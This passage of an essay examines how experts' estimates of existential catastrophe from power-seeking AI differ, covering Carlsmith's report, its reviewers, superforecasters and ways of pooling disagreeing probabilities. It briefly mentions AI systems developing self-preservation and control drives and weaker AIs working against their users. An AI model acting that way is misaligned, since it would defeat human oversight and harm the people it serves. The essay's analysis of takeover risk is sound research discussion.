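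Soares replied that turning it round in this way changes nothing. In Carlsmith's positive version, humanity survives if any one of several things happens, so cautious 50% guesses on six of them would put survival at 98%. Soares thought a proper check would list things that must all go right for humanity to survive. With three such things, given illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%, so similarly cautious guesses now give a high probability of doom.

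Carlsmith replied that the strength of such a list depends on whether survival requires everything on it. Humanity might survive with less time than it would like if alignment turned out to be easy, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem.

Lifland made a related case with an analogy from board games, where good players think about "win conditions", positions from which they can expect to win. For AI, a win condition is a stable state in which nobody is likely to deploy a system that takes over. Asking how humanity gets there, rather than how one catastrophe unfolds, draws attention to every developer who could prevent it. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future overall would mean considering human misuse of AI, dangers unrelated to AI and much else outside the report's scope. Lifland accepted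 that some of this was out of scope, but said that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

The best defence of splitting the argument into steps is that some events require many things to happen. Carlsmith's example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards, on New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone who estimates the probability of this directly, without multiplying the probabilities of the steps, will overestimate it. The steps need to match the real structure of the event, and Carlsmith thought that his did so fairly well. He doubted that most of the danger lay in scenarios his premises missed.

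The reviewers' own corrections suggest how much the format matters. Kokotajlo's stated total is 1.5 times the product of his probabilities, and Garfinkel's guess was about five times the product of his. Those differences are large for anyone choosing between 1% and 5%, but the reviewers differ from each other by much more. Soares's total is about 190 times Garfinkel's product and nearly 40 times Garfinkel's guess of about 2%.

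### The superforecasters

In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with a strong measured record on short-range questions. They answered nearly the same questions as the earlier reviewers, plus one about the multiple-stage fallacy.

The superforecasters' combined figures, from May 2023, were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises (80% for timelines, 90% for incentives and 58% for alignment difficulty) and far lower for the last three (25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe). The product of their first three figures is twice Carlsmith's, and the product of their last three is about one fiftieth of his. So they expected dangerous systems but thought people would cope with them. They were also much less sure than Carlsmith that losing power to AI would ruin the future.

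The superforecasters' overall figure was 1%. Their six medians multiply to only 0.2%, but as Beard and colleagues had warned, the product of medians need not match the overall figure. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, which they thought 40% likely. Multiplying 6% by 40% gives 2.4%, so much of the jump from 1% to 6% comes from assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The rest could come from the extra 130 years or from scenarios outside Carlsmith's six premises. Carlsmith moved only a little towards their figures.

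### What has changed since

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help the AI company Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future. That is consistent with his "above 10%" from 2022, but the new figure has no deadline and isn't limited to the six premises, so it doesn't show whether his estimate for 2070 has changed.

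Carlsmith thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knew was to get lucky, or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem quickly, even though those systems might be unreliable or working against their users. Spending much of a year on the details had made him more pessimistic. He said that his new job might bias him, but a stake in an AI company's success would more naturally push him towards optimism.

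Events have moved the first premise most. Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance by 2070, Aschenbrenner 25% and Garfinkel 30%. Those figures look very low now that Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three. Suppose that everyone now gave timelines 100% and left their other figures alone. Wallace's total would rise to about 17%, Carlsmith's to 8%, Aschenbrenner's to 2% and Garfinkel's to 1.4%. Thorstad's would still be only 0.00003%. (Leaving the other figures alone is generous to the optimists, since an early arrival gives people less time to solve alignment.)

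The second premise looks stronger too. In 2021 Carlsmith doubted it mainly because AI might be useful without doing its own planning. By 2025 he was writing about increasingly dangerous AI agents and companies building them under "unprecedented commercial and geopolitical pressures".

*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. This is evidence against Thorstad's 0.1% for the premise on alignment difficulty, but it bears on only part of that premise, which also requires that dangerous systems look attractive enough to deploy. Pachocki also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. If they do, they would be the kind of correction that Aschenbrenner and the superforecasters were counting on, and a reason to lower the probabilities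 of the fourth and fifth premises.

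## What the spreads imply for deference

Suppose someone reads Carlsmith's report and settles on 5%, then learns that two other readers, Soares and Thorstad, gave more than 77% and 0.00002% respectively. Epistemic peers are people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about how much someone should change their estimate on learning that a peer reached a different one.

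### The case for moving to the middle

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defended the equal weight view, on which people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. In his main argument, two friends judge a long series of horse races and initially have no reason to think either is the better judge. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident of having been right. After a hundred disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right in about seventy, and would conclude that the other is a worse judge without having checked a single result. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that the friend should have been only 50% confident each time.

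The circumstances of a disagreement can give one side more reason to trust its answer. In an example Elga takes from the philosopher David Christensen, two diners split a modest bill, and one calculates that each owes $28 while the other calculates $280. The first can stay confident, because anyone would have said beforehand that an absurd-looking answer is probably the wrong one. But if the second diner finds $28 just as absurd, and past disputes of this kind have gone either way, neither has more reason than the other to stay confident.

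Elga's view requires less deference on hard questions than it seems to. Two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion probably also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of the dying. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these, so neither would have expected the other to be right about abortion. They therefore aren't peers on that question, even if both are clever.

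Disagreement about AI risk looks more like disagreement about abortion than about a horse race, because it involves many connected questions. In Field's survey, people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Another group expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry. Someone in either group can therefore think the other is wrong about several related questions.

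If people defer only to those who share their outlook, nobody has to take the other groups' estimates into account. The five MIRI respondents in Bensinger's survey would converge on their mean of 80%, the six from OpenAI would converge on theirs of 21%, and the gap between the two means would not change.

Elga's point is better applied one subject at a time, since someone can be a peer on one subject and not on another. With Carlsmith's premises, a reader can defer separately on each. The first three concern whether people can and will build dangerous systems, and the last three concern what happens next. If a reader uses the figures from Good Judgment's superforecasters for the first three and Carlsmith's for the last three, the product is about 10%. If the sources are swapped, it is about 0.1%. A reader who trusts both sources equally, but on different subjects, can therefore reach estimates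 a hundred times apart, depending on which source they trust on which subject.

### The case against splitting the difference

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objected that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people with the same evidence give a claim 80% and 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. Splitting the difference moves both to 50%, although only one of them made a mistake. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, and both people misread it and say 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, once they learn of each other's estimates, it is reasonable for both to settle on 80%. Kelly doubts that averaging two misreadings is enough to make a belief rational.

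The total evidence view, an alternative to the equal weight view, counts both the original evidence and the fact that other people read it differently. Someone who judged the evidence correctly may still have to move toward the others' view, though not necessarily halfway. Even opponents of a strict equal split can accept this. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls it extremely implausible that a person could hear a peer disagree and not change their probability at all. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises a problem for Elga's equal weight view. Some philosophers reject the view, so anyone who accepts it has to become less confident in it.

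Kelly's advice is hard to follow because people who have misread the evidence don't know that they have. But it has different implications for readers who know the reasoning behind the estimates and readers who don't. Kelly agrees that someone who knows nothing about a question except what a group of peers think should weigh their opinions equally. A newcomer who has seen the percentages but none of the reasoning is close to that position. Someone who has worked through the reviews knows more, and may have noticed something that averaging the percentages would miss, such as how little supports Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty.

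### Where the middle is

The newcomer still needs a rule for pooling several people's probabilities into one. D'Qrill's *Higher-order evidence, reliability, and peer disagreement* describes almost exactly this problem, in which a minister receives probabilities from a dozen experts, at least two of whom differ, and must settle on a single probability. The minister knows how reliable each expert is, but nobody knows this about Carlsmith's dozen reviewers.

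Three common rules for combining probability estimates are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. The last converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the *n*th root of the product of all *n* odds, and converts the result back to a probability.

| Answers pooled | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 12 reviewers | 17% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
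| The same, without the two lowest | 20% | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| The same, without the two highest | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.45% |
| Bensinger's misalignment question (43 answers) | 40% | 30% | 37% |

(These figures put Soares at 77% and the anonymous academic at 0.001%. Soares actually gave more than that and the academic less.)

The mean responds to differences in percentage points, so high answers dominate it. Soares and Kokotajlo account for about 70% of the sum of the reviewers' answers. If Thorstad had answered 0.1%, which is five thousand times his actual figure, the mean would have risen by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The geometric mean of odds, which responds to ratios, would have doubled to 2.6%.

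The lowest answer in the survey was 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and the highest was 98%, or 49 to 1, so the two happen to cancel exactly. Thorstad's odds are about 1 to 5 million, and it would take a reviewer who was 99.99998% sure of doom to cancel them.

The mean is the right rule for someone who thinks exactly one of the twelve reviewers has the correct picture but doesn't know which. Each reviewer then has a one-in-twelve chance of being right, so the overall probability is the average of their estimates. But perhaps none of them has the correct picture. The mean also barely changes whether a reviewer's estimate is one in a thousand or one in five million.

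The main advantage of pooling odds is that the result is the same whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose two people give 50% and 10%, and both then see evidence that multiplies the odds of doom by nine. They move to 90% and 50%, with a mean of 70%. Averaging first gives 30%, and updating that average gives 79%. With the geometric mean of odds, the answer is 75% either way.

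The drawback is that one tiny estimate can greatly lower the pooled result, and an estimate of exactly zero makes it zero whatever everyone else thinks. People are also least reliable when estimating tiny probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on how it asked the question.

It would still be wrong to throw out low answers for being low. When one commenter on the reviews Carlsmith posted said they had guffawed at Thorstad's total, another replied that nothing is wrong in principle with extremely low probabilities. Anyone who considers millions of distinct possibilities has to give some of them almost no chance. The problem is taking the exact number of zeros seriously. If the academic's "less than 0.001%" meant a thousand times less, the geometric mean would fall from 1.3% to 0.7%.

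The median avoids this, but it leaves out most of what people said. If the five reviewers with the highest estimates had all answered 99%, the median would still be 2.8%.

The choice of pooling rule matters fairly little for Bensinger's survey, but it changes the pooled estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers by a factor of thirteen. The lowest of the reviewers' pooled estimates depends heavily on the two answers whose exact values are least meaningful.

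### Deferring a little to pessimists

In his review, Kokotajlo argued from "minimal deference to pessimists". A simple version of that argument takes a weighted mean of people's estimates. Anyone who gives Soares's 77% a weight of 10% ends up with at least 7.7%, even if everyone else's estimate is zero. Carlsmith's original 5% is consistent with giving Soares a weight of at most 6.5%. Optimists don't have a comparable effect, because giving a 10% weight to someone at zero lowers a person's figure by only a tenth.

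Pooling odds removes the floor. The weighted version raises each person's odds to the power of their weight and multiplies the results. The table shows the effect for a reader who gives their own estimate 90% of the weight.

| Reader starts at | Gives 10% weight to | Weighted mean | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Soares | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | Soares | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | Thorstad | 4.5% | 1.5% |

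When odds are pooled, Thorstad's estimate lowers the odds of a reader who starts at 5% by a larger factor than Soares's estimate raises them. So the argument works only if deference means something like "there's a 10% chance that Soares is right about all this". That is a natural meaning, but the result then depends entirely on the weight given to Soares, and 10% isn't obviously a minimal weight. Anyone confident enough of disaster could claim the same minimum.

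Someone at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours said they partly deferred "at a discount" to worried people who know a lot about AI, and ended up with an estimate near 5%. They added that this probably encourages those people to give more extreme figures, since listeners will mark them down.

Kokotajlo's second argument for a minimum risk estimate does not rely on deference. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he suggested that Carlsmith would surely allow at least a 10% chance of APS systems by 2035. Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe at about 50% if they came that soon, because society would have had little time to prepare. Multiplying the two gives a 5% risk by 2035, so the total by 2070 must be higher. Carlsmith rejected the 50%. AI progress since then has made the 10% look very cautious, so nearly all the remaining disagreement is about the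 50%.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Elga accepts that 99 peers who agree should outweigh one person's own judgement, provided they assessed the question independently. Aird warns that estimators had probably seen each other's figures, so their estimates may not be independent. If the errors of *n* people have an average correlation of *r*, their average answer is only as reliable as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, Bensinger's 43 answers would count as about three independent ones.

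Social pressure makes this worse. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) described feeling pushed to fully accept Soares's argument that Carlsmith's method is biased, when the principled response might be to give some probability to each side. People who yield to that pressure increase the number who agree but add no new judgement.

Bensinger's survey didn't ask whether a figure was an independent impression or an all-things-considered view, and the comments suggest he got both. One respondent at Open Philanthropy, who hadn't worked on AI for about four years, called their answer "more of a gestalt impression" than the product of an inside view. An FHI researcher could see worldviews on which the risk was below 10% and others on which it was much higher, but had no considered way to combine them. A future survey could ask everyone for both figures.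 Readers could then pool the independent impressions, and the gap between each person's two figures would show how much that person had already deferred.

### Whether argument or knowledge narrows the gap

If people disagree because they haven't heard each other's reasons, discussion should narrow their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It put 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in teams and offered prizes for reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

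The median superforecaster ended up putting the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. For extinction, which included any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. Neither forecast is the same as p(doom). Several teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down remote tribes. This is a reason to doubt extinction, but humanity could still lose control of its future if those tribes survived.

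The tournament was a poor test of persuasion, though. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and that it had sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. Another participant recalled that only about a third of their group had joined in. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same sort of hype that had disappointed people before, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The two groups also came from different circles, as 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

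The forecasts were also not independent of the earlier estimates. The background material listed seven of those estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who gave 22% for extinction, suspected that others had taken Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to go higher.

A survey after the tournament helps show where the two groups disagreed. Among its respondents, the experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 had been about nine times the superforecasters' (2% against 0.225%). Told to assume AGI by 2070, the experts gave 6% and the superforecasters 1%, a factor of six. When the question ran to 2200 instead, they gave 7% and 3%, little more than a factor of two. Much of the gap may therefore be about how soon AI becomes deadly rather than whether it ever does. However, only 23 AI experts answered these questions, and nobody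 had an incentive to be accurate.

Knowing more about AI safety seems to affect people's views a little. In Field's survey, 15% of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors) agreed that humans can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who didn't. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since worried people have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

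Field also gave each participant one of four short readings. One was by Aschenbrenner, who had put the risk at 0.5% as Carlsmith's reviewer but had since written a vivid account of AI's near future. Another was an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is unlikely to do much to change a belief that fits with many others, so this result is weak evidence about what longer study would do.

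### Whether Carlsmith should have moved further

Carlsmith gave three reasons for moving only a little towards the 1% estimate from Good Judgment's superforecasters. The arguments in their reviews hadn't persuaded him much. He didn't know how far to trust their numbers alone on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

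Elga would object to the first reason because Carlsmith's opinion of the arguments is part of the dispute. Kelly would allow it if Carlsmith judged the arguments correctly.

The second has held up fairly well. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert said $65 million. GPT-4, released in 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million. Participants also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance of this by 2030, and the five AI experts who answered gave 9%. Both figures now look much too low, especially the superforecasters'.

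These misses are weaker evidence against the 1% than they appear. Forecasts of slow progress can be proved wrong early, but no one can disprove a forecast that humanity will cope until it is too late to matter. Also, Good Judgment's group disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about how well people would cope with dangerous AI, and a good record of forecasting geopolitics may well be relevant to that question.

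The third reason is sound in principle, because people should change their estimates only as far as an opinion surprises them. If Carlsmith had reached his 10% in 2022 by averaging his own impression equally with a 1% from other people, his own impression would have been 19%. He didn't publish that impression separately, so nobody else can tell how much he had already allowed for other people's opinions.

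### When the number matters

Many choices are the same across most of the range. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, but its downsides are as bad as adding half a percentage point to that risk. The measure is worth taking only if the risk is above 5%. The reviewers' mean is above that threshold, while their median and geometric mean are below it. If the downsides were a tenth as large, the threshold would be 0.5%, and the measure would be worth taking on all three estimates.

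The tournament's organisers asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these threats, and only in the survey after the tournament.

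The survey respondent who gave Bensinger only ranges still called the problem a top priority. They had come to think that exact probabilities are critical for some decisions about which cause to work on, but unhelpful to people trying to take direct responsibility for solving the problem. A foundation dividing its budget between AI and pandemics may need to know whether the risk is 1% or 17%, but an engineer deciding which flaw in a model to fix next mostly doesn't need to.
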